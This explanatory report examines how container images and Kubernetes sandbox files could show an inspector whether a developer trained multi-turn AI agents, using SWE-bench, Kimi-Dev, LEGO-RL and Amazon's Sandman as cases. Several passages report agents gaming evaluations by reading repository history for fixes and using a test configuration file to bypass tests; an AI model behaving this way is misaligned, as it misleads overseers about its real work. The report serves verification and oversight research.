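# Container images and sandbox configurations as evidence of agent training

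## What the configuration files are and what an inspector would ask of them

Companies that build language models now train many of them to carry out tasks as well as answer questions. The model writes commands or code, a program runs them in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment that protects the machines around it), and the model reads the output before it acts again. A training run may need thousands of sandboxes at once, so engineers define them in files instead of setting them up by hand. These files include container images, which package a filesystem with its start-up settings; manifests for Kubernetes, the software many data centres use to start and stop containers; and settings for isolation, storage and network access. The files usually stay on disk after the sandboxes are gone, which may be within minutes.

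Suppose a law permits narrow AI tools and forbids autonomous agents. An inspector asks a developer how it trains its models and receives these files. The developer says that its models only answer questions and that the sandboxes check whether the programs in those answers work. The inspector wants to know whether the files fit that account and whether a dishonest developer would have handed over different ones.

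The law is hypothetical, but its parts come from published proposals. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued that AI could develop as a growing set of services with bounded tasks, and recommended guidelines to keep developers to that pattern. He considered general-purpose agents riskier and no more valuable. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, proposed a "Scientist AI" that estimates how probable an answer is and pursues no goals. They offer it as a research programme and a check on agents that others may build anyway, rather than as a ban. Two other proposals are closer to a ban. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, oppose systems that can write and run their own code "beyond predefined constraints", and prefer systems that people keep some control over. Anthony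 Aguirre, in Keep the Future Human's *Engineering the future*, would prohibit systems that combine high autonomy, generality and capability, and allow the rest as "Tool AI".

These proposals differ on which systems are acceptable, so a sandbox configuration would matter more to an inspector under some than under others. Aguirre counts AlphaGo, the Go program, among the least problematic systems because it is narrow and controllable, although it learned partly by playing long games against itself. Drexler devotes a chapter to why agents that learn in human-like environments can still provide bounded services, so a sandbox full of multi-step practice would not by itself trouble him, though he adds that such learning brings its own risks. Bengio and colleagues are much stricter about training. Their system learns from a static dataset, with no feedback loop to the outside world, and they distinguish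 it from a reinforcement learner in a simulated environment. Some proposed bans do not mention agency. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from two members of the US Congress, Sanders and Casar, defines the forbidden system mainly by what it can do, so a sandbox configuration would be a side issue.

An inspector needs a single rule to apply, which this report calls the *tool-only rule*. It allows a developer to train a system that gives an answer, a prediction or a single bounded operation and leaves the next step to a person. It forbids training a general language model to choose and carry out a series of actions toward a goal. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) similarly defines agents as systems that take actions independently, in pursuit of complex goals, with limited human oversight. The rule applies to training because a model that has learned to act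 keeps the skill even if the finished product is a plain chat window. This means it rules out some systems that Drexler would allow.

### Training over many turns, and training on one answer

*Multi-turn training*, which many engineers call agentic reinforcement learning, runs in a loop. In a small example task, the model must find which of 400 spreadsheets contains the same invoice twice.

1. **Task.** The training system draws the task from a collection and puts its description in front of the model.
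2. **Sandbox.** It starts a container from a *task image*, a container image that someone has prepared for this task, with the 400 spreadsheets already in it.
3. **Tool call.** The model writes a request in an agreed format, for example to list the files in a folder. The *harness*, a program between the model and the sandbox, picks out the request and passes it on.
4. **Result.** The harness adds the output, or the error message, to the text that the model reads next. The model makes another call. It might write a script, see it crash on a badly formatted date, and mend it. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the model gives its answer or reaches a limit.
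5. **Score.** A checking program compares the answer with the right one and returns a number, say 1 or 0. The whole attempt is one *rollout*.
6. **Weight update.** The *trainer* gathers many rollouts, often several of the same task, and changes the model's weights so that the actions in the better ones become likelier.

The last step has a compact form. Let $x$ be the task, $a_t$ what the model writes at turn $t$, $o_t$ what the sandbox returns, and $R$ the score, from which trainers usually subtract an average so that poor attempts count as negative. The simplest update moves the weights $\theta$ in the direction

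$$R \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid x, a_1, o_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}, o_{t-1})$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives to an action after everything it has read so far. A positive $R$ raises the probability of each action in the rollout and a negative one lowers it.

*Single-answer training* is the case $T=1$. The model reads the task, writes one finished answer, and receives a score. The update reduces to $R\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_1 \mid x)$, which contains no $o$. If the answer is a computer program, the developer still has to run it against tests, and a careful developer does that in an isolated sandbox. But the sandbox now contributes only to $R$, and the model never reads its output or responds to it. The developer in the example has a plausible story because both kinds of training need isolated containers that run code from a model.

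The boundary between tool calls and agents is less clear than the algebra suggests, and no particular value of $T$ marks it. Mitchell and colleagues distinguish a tool call, where the model picks a function and its inputs, from a multi-step agent, where the model also controls whether the program continues to another step. This test is usable and fits the tool-only rule well, but it leaves some awkward cases. For example, a developer who shows the model one error message and lets it try again has set $T=2$, but it would be odd to call the result an autonomous agent.

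The documentation of Agent Sandbox, an open-source Kubernetes project, includes a demonstration of "agentic reinforcement learning" built with Ray, a framework that spreads computation over many machines. The rollout program runs on trusted machines and sends generated code to a sandbox elsewhere. In the sample output, the code in the first episode raises an error and receives a reward of −1, while the rollout program keeps running. The code in the second episode prints 55 and receives +1. The output also includes a statement that the agent has learned, but the walkthrough has no trainer and only prints the rewards without changing any weights. An inspector who found these files would have a working environment for multi-turn training, labeled as reinforcement learning, but no evidence that anyone had trained a model with it.

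### The files and their fields

The excerpts that follow are invented and much shorter than real ones. The first is a readable summary of a container image.

```
layers
  sha256:4c1f...   Debian base system
  sha256:9ab0...   Python 3.11 and pandas
  sha256:e27d...   /data, 400 spreadsheets
  sha256:07fe...   /opt/tool-server
settings
  User         worker
  WorkingDir   /data
  Env          MAX_TURNS=40
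  Cmd          /opt/tool-server --port 8000
```

An image is a stack of *layers*, each a set of changes to the files beneath it. If two layers contain the same file, the upper layer's copy takes precedence. Stacking saves space because a thousand task images can share the Debian and Python layers and differ only near the top. The string after `sha256:` is a *digest*, a cryptographic hash of the contents. Changing even one byte changes the digest, so two parties with the same digest can be confident that they have the same contents.

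The settings take effect when a container starts. `User` is the account under which programs run, `WorkingDir` is the folder they start in, `Env` is a list of variables they can read, and `Cmd` is the program that runs first. Here that program is a server that waits for requests, which is what a harness needs. An image for single-answer scoring would more likely run a test script and exit. `MAX_TURNS=40` has no effect unless a program reads it, and the developer could as easily have copied it from a template as set it for agent training.

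Kubernetes starts containers in *pods*, the smallest units it runs. A *manifest* declares what a pod should contain.

```
kind: Pod
metadata:
  name: sbx-7f3a
  labels:
    job: invoices-18
spec:
  activeDeadlineSeconds: 5400
  containers:
  - name: runtime
    image: registry.example/tasks/inv-0417@sha256:c83e...
    resources:
      limits:
        cpu: "2"
        memory: 4Gi
```

The labels are free text. Kubernetes attaches no meaning to `invoices-18`, but other programs use labels to find pods that belong together, so a developer who deletes them may break something. Kubernetes stops the pod after the time set in `activeDeadlineSeconds`, in this case 90 minutes. The `limits` cap the processor time and memory the container can use.

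The `image` line here ends in a digest, which fixes the contents. Many manifests instead use a tag such as `latest`, which anyone with access to the registry can move to a new image. The sample manifest from Agent Sandbox uses a tag and makes Kubernetes check the registry every time a container starts. Two pods created from that manifest a week apart could hold different software, and an inspector with only the manifest could not tell which software either pod held.

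Another setting selects how strongly the container is isolated.

```
kind: Pod
spec:
  runtimeClassName: sealed
---
kind: RuntimeClass
metadata:
  name: sealed
handler: runsc
```

An ordinary container shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with the machine it runs on, and a flaw in that kernel can let code escape. The handler `runsc` belongs to *gVisor*, which answers the container's system calls from its own user-space kernel, so the container rarely touches the machine's kernel. A different handler could start a *microVM*, a small virtual machine with a separate kernel. The name `sealed` is arbitrary, and `runsc` is too in a sense, because the software on each machine determines what the handler starts. Strong isolation is evidence that the developer distrusts the code inside, but of little else, since people also distrust code from customers and from single-answer models.

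Storage takes two entries, one to choose a disk and one to place it in the container's filesystem.

```
    volumeMounts:
    - name: work
      mountPath: /workspace
  volumes:
  - name: work
    persistentVolumeClaim:
      claimName: work-7f3a
```

Files that a program writes to `/workspace` go to a disk that can remain after the pod is deleted. If the configuration used `emptyDir` instead of `persistentVolumeClaim`, the files would be deleted with the pod. Keeping the disk allows work to resume later, perhaps by a model partway through a long task or a customer returning the next day.

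The last excerpt is an *egress rule*, which limits the outside addresses that a sandbox may contact.

```
kind: NetworkPolicy
spec:
  podSelector:
    matchLabels:
      job: invoices-18
  policyTypes: [Egress]
  egress:
  - to:
    - ipBlock:
        cidr: 10.20.0.15/32
    ports:
    - port: 443
```

The rule applies to every pod labeled `invoices-18`. It allows those pods to open connections only to 10.20.0.15, an internal address, on the port for encrypted web traffic, though Kubernetes relies on separate networking software to enforce this. The harness can still reach the pods because the rule covers only connections that start inside them. The file doesn't show what runs at that address. It could be a store of Python packages or a grading service, and the two would suggest rather different things.

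A configuration file written for reinforcement learning may contain little that points to training, as Agent Sandbox's manifest shows. It selects gVisor and a general Python image, opens port 8888, requests a quarter of a processor core and 512 mebibytes of memory, and keeps five pods running in advance so that no rollout has to wait for one to start. The only hints of training are the names of the template, `ray-python-template`, and the pool, `ray-pool`, and they are weak hints because people also use Ray for plenty of other things. With different names, the same file would suit a spreadsheet assistant that runs short scripts for office workers.

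### Three questions about one folder

Much confusion about such files comes from running three questions together.

- **Affordances:** what could a model do in this environment?
- **Activity:** did anything act there over many steps?
- **Learning:** did the results change a model's weights?

Bengio and colleagues use "affordances" to mean a system's ability to act in the world. They list intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness as three properties of an agent, and argue that dangerous agency needs all three.

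A configuration bears most directly on affordances. Its fields specify which programs are present, which account runs them, how long they may run, where they can write and what they can contact. The written settings can differ from what the sandbox allowed, but an inspector who reads them carefully can still learn a fair amount. For example, the invented image above has Python, 400 spreadsheets and a server that accepts commands, so a model with a harness could work through the files over many turns.

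A configuration file doesn't show whether an agent ever used the sandbox. An engineer writes the file before anything runs, and it looks the same afterwards whether the pod handled 40 tool calls, one, or none. Evidence of activity comes from what running sandboxes produce, such as command logs, saved disks, or the harness's record of each call. The configuration can still make activity more or less plausible. A 90-minute limit and a persistent disk would be odd for a four-second job, though engineers do copy generous defaults from one project to the next.

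The sandbox returns output and perhaps a score, and the trainer changes the model's weights on other machines, typically ones with many AI chips. The container is the same whether a trainer used the score or a researcher put it in a chart. A sandbox file can contain an indirect link to training, such as a label with the name of a training job or a permitted address that belongs to a trainer, but the inspector then has to follow that link to records outside the folder.

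A violation of the tool-only rule requires both activity and learning, the two points on which the configuration files offer the least evidence. A rule against affordances, forbidding sandboxes that accept repeated commands, would be simpler, but it would also forbid testing whether a supposed tool can act as an agent, which an inspector might well want a developer to do. It would also overlook the danger from the trained weights. Tight isolation and a closed network protect the surrounding machines during training, but the weights can later run anywhere, with whatever tools the next user connects.

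### How much a trace counts

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes verification mechanisms as processes or tools that give one party greater confidence that another is keeping to the rules. The paper deals mainly with the location of AI chips, the size of training runs and the authenticity of model tests, but notes that later agreements might have to cover what happens after a model's initial training, which is when multi-turn training usually happens. Its definition is useful here because a folder of configuration files will seldom prove whether agents were trained, but it can change how likely an inspector thinks it is, and it helps to say by how much.

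A trace, meaning any feature of the files that an inspector might point to, counts for a hypothesis to the extent that it is likelier under that hypothesis than under its rivals. That is its *evidential weight*. With $M$ for "these sandboxes served multi-turn training" and $E$ for the trace, Bayes' rule puts it in one line:

$$\frac{P(M \mid E)}{P(\text{not } M \mid E)} = \frac{P(M)}{P(\text{not } M)} \times \frac{P(E \mid M)}{P(E \mid \text{not } M)}$$

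The left side is the odds of multi-turn training after the inspector has seen the trace, and the first factor on the right is the odds before. The second factor, the likelihood ratio, measures how strongly the trace counts as evidence. If it equals 1, the trace leaves the odds unchanged, however suggestive it looks. The ratio for gVisor in a manifest is probably close to 1, because multi-turn training makes gVisor likely, but so does almost every other reason to run untrusted code.

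The serious alternatives to $M$ are single-answer training, evaluation (running a model through tasks to measure its performance, without changing its weights), and hosting, where a company rents out sandboxes and its customers decide what runs in them.

| Use of the sandboxes | Does a model act over many steps? | Do the results change the developer's model? |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-turn training | Yes | Yes |
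| Single-answer training | No | Yes |
| Evaluation | Often | No |
| Hosting for customers | If the customer's program does | Not unless the host trains on the records |

The probability of a trace under "not $M$" is an average over these rival explanations, weighted by how plausible each one was beforehand. So a trace can be evidence against the developer's own account and still leave multi-turn training unproven. For example, a disk that persists after its pod is deleted is hard to reconcile with single-answer scoring, but it is routine in hosting. The disk changes the odds only a little if the developer also has a hosting business, but it is much stronger evidence if the developer has no customers and runs no long evaluations. The inspector therefore has to learn something about the company before judging how strong the evidence in the files is.

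Evaluation is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. A developer can test and train a model with the same task images, harness and scoring program, so the sandbox files need not differ. A developer can also save the transcripts of an evaluation and train on them later.

An inspector can easily count one piece of evidence many times. If one script generated ten thousand manifests with the label `rollout` from one template, they are together one piece of evidence, because the label reflects one engineer's choice of word. Multiplying likelihood ratios is valid only if each trace would still be informative after the inspector had seen the others.

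The inspector must also consider that the developer chose what to put in the folder, knowing the purpose of the visit. The evidence is therefore that this developer handed over files with these features. An incriminating label that is still there keeps most of its weight, because a guilty developer had good reason to remove it and an innocent one had little reason to add it. But if removing the label takes one line of code, a guilty developer is about as likely as an innocent one to present a folder without it, so the likelihood ratio for such a folder is close to 1.

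## Two task images compared: repairing a repository and scoring one answer

SWE-bench, a public collection of 2,294 software-repair tasks, provides real task images for trying out these questions. Each task comes from a GitHub issue, often a bug report, in one of 12 Python projects. A model receives the issue and the project's code as it stood just before the developers fixed it, and must change the code so that it passes the tests that came with the real fix. Epoch AI, a research organisation that benchmarks new models, published images for 2,290 of the tasks and explained how it builds the one for django__django-13371, a repair to the web framework Django.

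### A Django image, item by item

The build has three stages, and each adds layers to the one before. This listing condenses them, with the settings and the name underneath.

```
base       ubuntu:22.04
           Miniconda
           an account named "nonroot"
env        /root/setup_env.sh
           Python 3.6 environment "testbed"
           packages that Django needs
instance   /root/setup_repo.sh
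           /testbed, Django at commit 3a9f192b...
settings   WorkingDir  /testbed
           Cmd         (none set)
name       swe-bench.eval.x86_64.django__django-13371
```

Ubuntu and Miniconda, which installs Python, provide almost no evidence because people use them to run all kinds of Python programs. The `nonroot` account adds no evidence either, because the build creates it but never switches to it.

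The repository is the most informative item. The build copies Django's code from GitHub and sets it back to commit 3a9f192b, the saved state just before the fix. A programmer working on Django normally wants the newest code, so an old state suggests that someone wanted the bug to be there. Engineers often reproduce old bugs to study them, which could explain a single image like this. But SWE-bench has 850 Django tasks, and a registry with 850 copies of Django, each set to the state just before a different fix, is almost certainly a set of repair tasks. Even those images wouldn't show whether a model was being trained or tested on the tasks, or whether it worked in steps or submitted a single patch (a file that lists changes to the code).

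The build creates a Python 3.6 environment and installs the packages this version of Django needs, which makes sense only if someone means to run the code. Training a model on Django's source as plain text would require none of this. But a scoring program also has to run the code, so the packages don't show whether the image was built for an agent to work in or for a scoring program.

The build scripts mostly leave package versions open, so two builds made months apart from the same scripts can differ in their contents and therefore in their digests. If an inspector finds that the digest of a developer's image does not match that of a public image, the reason may only be that the developer built the image on another day.

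The tests that decide the score are missing from the image. It contains Django's test suite as of the old commit, and the harness adds the tests from the real fix when it grades. Their absence prevents a model from finding them by looking through the files, but it also follows from the ordinary grading procedure, so it need not be a deliberate precaution. According to SWE-bench's *Evaluation Harness Reference*, the harness sets up a container, applies a patch that a model has already written, runs the tests and grades the result. SWE-bench's *Harness API* lists a fixed path for that patch, `/tmp/patch.diff`. A file at that path on a saved disk would be good evidence that someone graded a patch in the container, but no evidence of how the model produced it.

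An agent's commands would start in the working directory, `/testbed`, where the build makes every file writable by every account. This access would work for a model editing files or a harness applying a patch. A start-up command might have distinguished these uses, but Epoch AI's build files don't set one. Whoever starts the container supplies the command, which would be recorded in another file, if it is recorded at all.

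Both setup scripts stay in the image after the build. `/root/setup_repo.sh` contains the repository's address, the exact commit and the order of the installation steps. *How We Made SWE-Bench 50x Smaller* (2025), by the coding-agent company LogicStar, lists other leftovers, including the caches of two package managers and the Miniconda installer, which added 136 MB to every image. (A section below covers cleaning.) Such leftovers are good evidence of where an image came from, but they date from before the first container started, so they can't show what anyone later did with the image.

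Storage size is a poor guide to how many tasks a developer has. LogicStar reduced the 500 images of SWE-bench Verified, a hand-checked subset, from 240 GiB to a single 5 GiB file, mostly by storing only the differences between one task and the next. An inspector looking for racks of storage could overlook a file that small.

Django's version history takes up 291 of the 330 MB in the top layer of the original build. Epoch AI points out that a model should be able to read a project's past, as a human developer would, but not its future, which contains the fix. Setting the code back to an old commit may not be enough, since version tags and stray commits can still lead to later code. Epoch AI thought this kind of cheating was unlikely with the models of the time, but LogicStar reports that agents have exploited future commits. An intact history is compatible with every use of the image, but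 a developer who hid later commits was probably worried that something inside the sandbox could look for them.

The image's name includes the word `eval`, but this is weak evidence for a developer's claim to have only tested models, because names carry over when projects reuse build scripts. A training task described further down has an image whose name begins with `sweb.eval`. Amazon's engineers have trained on tasks from SWE-bench Verified itself. AgentFly, a framework for training agents, keeps training images and SWE-bench test images in separate folders of one directory, so a developer could switch an image between training and testing by changing a path.

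When SWE-bench introduced its container-based harness for grading, its README (2024) mentioned that agents could also use the containers to develop solutions iteratively. Epoch AI uses them that way and limits the whole conversation between model and sandbox to 300,000 tokens. EvalScope, an evaluation program, runs a multi-turn agent on a related benchmark and then grades the agent's patch under the same sandbox configuration. In NVIDIA's documentation for similar software, a separate component, the solver, determines whether to run one script or start a multi-turn agent, and the sandbox is the same either way.

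The Django image is strong evidence that someone wanted models to repair code and wanted to find out whether the repairs worked. It is about equally likely to exist under multi-turn training, single-answer training or evaluation, so it barely helps the inspector tell which of these it was used for.

### Google's sandbox, which runs one finished script

Google's *High-Performance Distributed RL on GKE Standard*, a tutorial for Google's hosted Kubernetes service, uses a task from the same benchmark for single-answer training. Like the earlier demonstration, it uses Agent Sandbox, but it also includes a trainer that updates the model's weights.

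1. A script puts the text of one Django issue into the prompt, together with the full contents of the file that has the bug. It downloads that file from GitHub, so the model doesn't need the sandbox in order to read the code.
2. A small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, writes four separate answers. Each should contain a shell script that edits the file.
3. For each answer, the program claims a waiting sandbox, runs the shell script once with a limit of 60 seconds, and deletes the sandbox.
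4. The reward is 1 if the script ends without an error and 0.1 if it fails. An answer with no script in the right format gets 0.
5. The trainer compares the four rewards with their average and adjusts the weights. If the rewards are 1, 1, 0.1 and 0, the average is 0.525, so the update makes the first two answers likelier and the other two less likely.

None of the sandbox's output goes back to the model, so this is the case $T=1$ from the previous section, even though Google introduces the subject as training "LLM agents". According to a comment in the code, the reward is based on the share of tests passed, but the function runs no tests, so a script that does nothing gets the full reward. Google calls the reward a simple heuristic and notes that a real system would first install the right version of Django. Someone inspecting only the image might well conclude that the developer was training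 a model to repair Django, but the model could at most have learned to write shell scripts that don't crash.

Google's image and the SWE-bench image have a good deal in common. Both contain a clone of Django with its version history, separate Python environments with packages already installed, and a directory that the running program can write to. They differ in these respects:

| Setting | SWE-bench image | Google's sandbox |
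|---|---|---|
| Version of Django | The commit just before a known fix, without the tests for that fix | The newest code at the time of the build, with the fix and its tests already in it |
| Python | 3.6 | 3.9 and 3.10 |
| Account | None chosen, so the administrator account | An ordinary user |
| Name attached to Git commits | None set | "Agent" |
| Start-up program | None set | A server that accepts commands on port 8888 |
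| Isolation | Left to whoever starts the container | gVisor, with all special privileges removed |
| Processor and memory | Left to whoever starts the container | 2 cores and 4 GiB |

Agents demonstrably work for many turns in the SWE-bench image, although it has no command server and doesn't mention agents. Judging from the table alone, Google's image looks more like an agent's sandbox. It has a command server in a folder named `/opt/sandbox-agent`, and its build file explains the Git identity as a way to let "the agent" run Git commands. But the tutorial copied that server from Agent Sandbox's general-purpose image, and the server can accept one command or many, so its presence doesn't show that an agent worked there for many turns.

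Even the pool of ten waiting sandboxes is weak evidence of long sessions. Google added it because starting a fresh container for every answer would slow training, and that delay matters most when each job takes only a second or two.

Single-answer and multi-turn training differ in the Python script that drives the run. To convert the tutorial to multi-turn training, a developer would put the command that this script sends to the sandbox into a loop, add each output to the prompt and ask the model for another step. The image, pod template and pool could stay the same. An inspector should therefore ask for the driving script or, failing that, for records of how many commands each sandbox received between its creation and deletion.

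### Kimi-Dev: thousands of images and mostly single answers

Google's tutorial trains on one task, but Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, did something close to building thousands of repository images just to score finished answers. *Kimi-Dev* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a sandbox platform with over 25,000 container images that can run more than 10,000 sandboxes at once. The model trained on it repairs software in fixed steps. It names the files that need changing, receives their contents and writes an edit. In a second role, it writes a test that should expose the bug. A program, not the model, decides the order of the steps.

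The 25,000 images belong to a platform that Moonshot also used for other work. The paper lists 9,873 images for Kimi-Dev itself, taken from three public collections: 3,846 from SWE-bench-extra, 3,671 from R2E-Gym-Lite and 2,356 from SWE-Gym. SWE-Gym was published for training software agents, so an inspector could not have told from its name or origin that Moonshot was using the tasks for single answers.

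Kimi-Dev's training had four stages.

| Stage | Multi-turn material? | Role of the containers |
|---|---|---|
| Further training on about 150 billion tokens of text | In part: simulated agent transcripts | None for those transcripts |
| Fine-tuning on worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1 | No | Checking patches |
| Reinforcement learning on code edits | No | Running tests to compute the reward |
| Fine-tuning on 5,016 public agent transcripts | Yes, by imitation | None |

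The reinforcement learning closely fits the definition of single-answer training. The prompt contained the full text of the relevant files, the model wrote one response, and a container ran the tests and returned 1 or 0. A bug fix scored 1 if all the tests passed, and a test written by the model scored 1 if it failed on the faulty code and passed after the real fix was applied. The team sampled ten responses for each of 1,024 problems.

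Scoring single answers could also use that many sandboxes. To solve one issue after training, Kimi-Dev uses no agent. It writes 40 candidate patches and 40 candidate tests, discards the tests that don't reproduce the bug, and runs the rest against each patch. That makes up to 1,600 combinations per issue, or up to 800,000 for the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified.

The paper confirms that even thousands of repository images do not prove multi-turn training, but a single case cannot show how often such images have an innocent explanation. Yang and colleagues chose fixed steps partly because reinforcement learning over long sequences of actions was often unstable, and they cite work in which training collapsed once attempts ran beyond a few dozen steps. Because developers have since become better at this kind of training, an inspector who found 25,000 repository images in late 2026 would have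 more reason to suspect it than one who found them in 2025.

The table also shows a result that complicates the inspector's work, because Kimi-Dev learned to act as an agent without Moonshot's sandboxes. In the first stage, the team wanted examples of an agent at work, but many of its repository snapshots had no working container. It therefore disabled shell commands and simulated an agent that could only open, search and edit files. For the editing half, the team rewrote real code changes as transcripts, presenting each developer's commit message as the agent's reasoning. This produced about 10 billion tokens, which the team weighted fourfold, so simulated agent work made up roughly a quarter of the stage.

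The last stage fine-tuned the model on transcripts that another research group had recorded with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and put online. The model could then work through up to 100 turns, and it solved 48.6% of SWE-bench Verified on the first attempt. Before this stage, it had solved 60.4% by following fixed steps and using all 40 patches and 40 tests.

Neither stage was multi-turn training as defined here, because the model imitated finished transcripts and received no reward for its own actions. The tool-only rule would still forbid both stages, since it covers any training that teaches a general model to carry out a series of actions. An inspector who looked only at sandboxes would have found correctly described single-answer scoring and missed the violation.

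The permitted training also meant that the forbidden kind needed far less data. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the original Qwen model and Kimi-Dev, at several stages of its training, on the same agent transcripts. After reinforcement learning on single answers, Kimi-Dev needed about 100 transcripts to match the best first-attempt score that the original model reached with all 5,016. Fine-tuning took two hours at most. A developer could therefore train a model for months in ways the rule allows, with every sandbox open to inspection, and then train it to act as an agent in an afternoon.

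### Where the harness runs

For multi-turn training that does use sandboxes, the harness is the most useful thing to look for, and whether any of it appears in the files depends on where it runs. *LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), by a team from Huawei and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, trained a Qwen model with three existing coding harnesses (OpenHands, Claude Code and OpenCode). The harness runs unmodified inside the sandbox, next to the repository. When it needs the model's next action, it sends a request out to a server, where a proxy records the exact tokens and their probabilities for the trainer.

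The OpenHands run trained the model on multi-turn attempts, whose average length grew from 47 turns to 83. The model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 64.0% to 70.4%.

An inspector who opened one of LEGO-RL's task images would still not find a harness, because LEGO-RL keeps it on separate storage and attaches it, read-only, when a sandbox starts. It does this for speed, since attaching the harness took about half a second and installing it in each sandbox took nearly eight. In Kubernetes, an attachment like this appears among the storage entries in the pod's manifest. The inspector would need the image, the manifest and the contents of the storage, because an entry with a generic name such as `tools` could refer to anything.

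A harness can also run on another machine and send commands to the container. Google's command server would support this, but the server would be the only trace in the image, and single-answer training can use it too. The SWE-bench image doesn't even need a server, because Docker can run commands in a container from outside. The evidence of many turns is then on the machine that runs the harness, so a complete set of sandbox files could lack it even if no one had removed anything.

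Harness files inside a sandbox are hard to reconcile with single-answer training, which doesn't require a program to pass tool calls. They are much weaker evidence against a developer who says that the sandboxes were for evaluation or for customers. Programmers also use Claude Code and OpenCode in their everyday work, so a copy in a container may have belonged to an engineer. To find out whether a model was learning from the activity in the sandbox, the inspector would have to look at the proxy. LEGO-RL's trainer uses the probability of every token to compute its updates, while an evaluation needs the transcript and the score but seldom needs those probabilities.

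LEGO-RL reports that, before it added defences, agents read the repository history for hints at rates between 4.6% and 20.5%. The system now collapses the history into a single commit while the agent works and restores it before grading. This happens in the running sandbox, so the stored image may still contain the full history. The code that hides and restores the history would be the evidence to look for, and it would count against a claim of single-answer training. A single script written in advance could also try to fetch a later version of a file, but a model that never sees the repository has much less opportunity to search it. However, people who evaluate agents have the same reason to hide the history as people who train them.

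The team also packs the software that the tests depend on into the task image, so that grading works offline and a network failure can't cause a good repair to score zero. These packages are weak evidence of agent training, because they saved no time in the team's measurements and single-answer scoring needs reliable grading just as much. A separate program, covered in a later section, controls the sandbox's network access.

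The files around the image are more revealing. Du and colleagues print one training task in full, a repair to a small Python project called sepal_ui. Its image is named `sweb.eval.x86_64.12rambau_1776_sepal_ui-814`, in the style of SWE-bench. A short settings file sets separate time limits of 3,000 seconds for the agent and the verifier, the program that grades the result. The tests are in a separate folder, which the system copies into the sandbox only after the agent has finished.

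A time limit for the agent, separate from the one for grading, is fairly direct evidence that someone expected a model to act in the sandbox for a while. In a sample of 3,699 attempts with OpenHands, the agent did work for 14 minutes on average, while half of the gradings took about four seconds or less. But the settings file uses a format from Harbor, an open-source framework for both evaluating and improving agents, so the time limit doesn't show that the model was being trained.

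The list of tasks is better evidence of learning. Du and colleagues began with 36,884 candidates and kept 2,699, after removing tasks that failed basic checks and then keeping only those that a model had solved one, two or three times in four tries. Their trainer learns from differences between attempts at the same task, and a task that the model always or never solves produces none. An evaluator would normally keep the easy and hard tasks, because without them the score no longer reflects the model's overall ability. A list filtered in this way therefore points to reinforcement learning. It can't be used to tell how many turns each attempt took, because Yang and colleagues, who trained on single answers, also began by removing problems that their model had failed sixteen times in a row.

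## Amazon's Kubernetes sandboxes: sessions that persist and belong to a training job

A filtered task list suggests that a model learned from its attempts, and a harness inside a sandbox suggests that the attempts took many turns, but neither links a particular sandbox to a particular training run. In Sandman, a service Amazon built to supply sandboxes for multi-turn training, the pod settings provide that link. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the service works and what it did over two weeks in October 2026, so readers can compare what an inspector would guess from the settings with what Amazon was doing.

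### One rollout, from the first pod to the reward

Most of the published measurements come from software-repair tasks like the Django example. A program called an agent worker, which runs outside the sandbox and serves as the harness, takes a task and requests a sandbox from Sandman. Sandman creates a pod from the unmodified task image and attaches `execd`, a small background program that waits for commands. `execd` is attached read-only, so nothing in the sandbox can alter it. A typical pod gets 2 processor cores and 8 GiB of memory.

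In each turn, the model writes a command or a file edit, the worker sends it to `execd` over the cluster's network, and the worker adds the output to the model's next input. `execd` passes every command to the same shell, so if the model moves to another folder, sets a variable or starts a test server, that change is still there at the next call. The model runs on other machines, and the sandbox sits idle while the model writes.

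When the model stops, the trainer extracts a patch by comparing the repository with its starting commit. The current version leaves out test configuration files because an earlier agent had used one to bypass the tests. Sandman then creates a second pod from the same image, where a grading program applies the patch, restores the official tests and runs them. The trainer receives the reward and releases the pods. It compares the rewards of eight attempts at the same task and makes the better ones more likely. Google's tutorial uses a similar method, but each attempt there is one script instead of a series of actions.

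### What the pod's settings give away

Of these settings, the attached daemon looks like the strongest evidence of agent training. It accepts requests to run a command, read a file, write a file or reset the shell, and it keeps the shell alive between requests. A scoring program has little need for a persistent shell, because it can put all its steps in one script. An inspector with only the task image would miss the daemon, but it has to appear in the pod's manifest.

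But Sandman attaches the same daemon to its grading pods, where no model is working. Of the 3.13 million sandboxes it created in the two weeks, about 1.24 million were for rollouts and 1.89 million for grading, partly because one rollout could use two grading pods. Amazon's engineers also use grading pods to check tasks before training, by grading a known correct patch and an empty one, with no model involved at any stage. The daemon is therefore good evidence that a program could send the pod one command after another, but much weaker evidence that a model chose them.

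Amazon plans to release `execd` as open source. An inspector could then recognise an unaltered copy by its hash, but finding one would be weaker evidence of agent training once other people used it for other purposes.

A Sandman session lasts only as long as its pod. The manifest includes a workspace setting, but files a model writes disappear when Sandman deletes the pod, unless someone has copied them. Agent Sandbox can give a pod a stable identity and persistent storage. Its developers recommend it for running finished agents and for programmers' development environments, so a long-lived session is at least as consistent with a hosting business as with training.

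Sandman also uses labels. If a request for a sandbox times out and the pod appears late, the service checks the pod for what Yan and colleagues call an agent label. It deletes the pod if it has the label and otherwise keeps it for someone else to use. An inspector would notice the word "agent" in a label, and this label is better evidence than a word left over from a template because Sandman uses it to decide which pods to delete. A developer could still rename it in an afternoon. According to Kubernetes' *Labels and Selectors*, users can change labels at any time, so the developer would only have to update their own programs to use the new word.

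Sandman's pods also lack a service-account token, a credential for contacting the software that controls the cluster. Kubernetes gives programs in a pod this token by default, as its *Configure Service Accounts for Pods* explains. Without one in the pod, code from a model can't use it to create or delete other pods. This is a sensible precaution with any untrusted code, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1.

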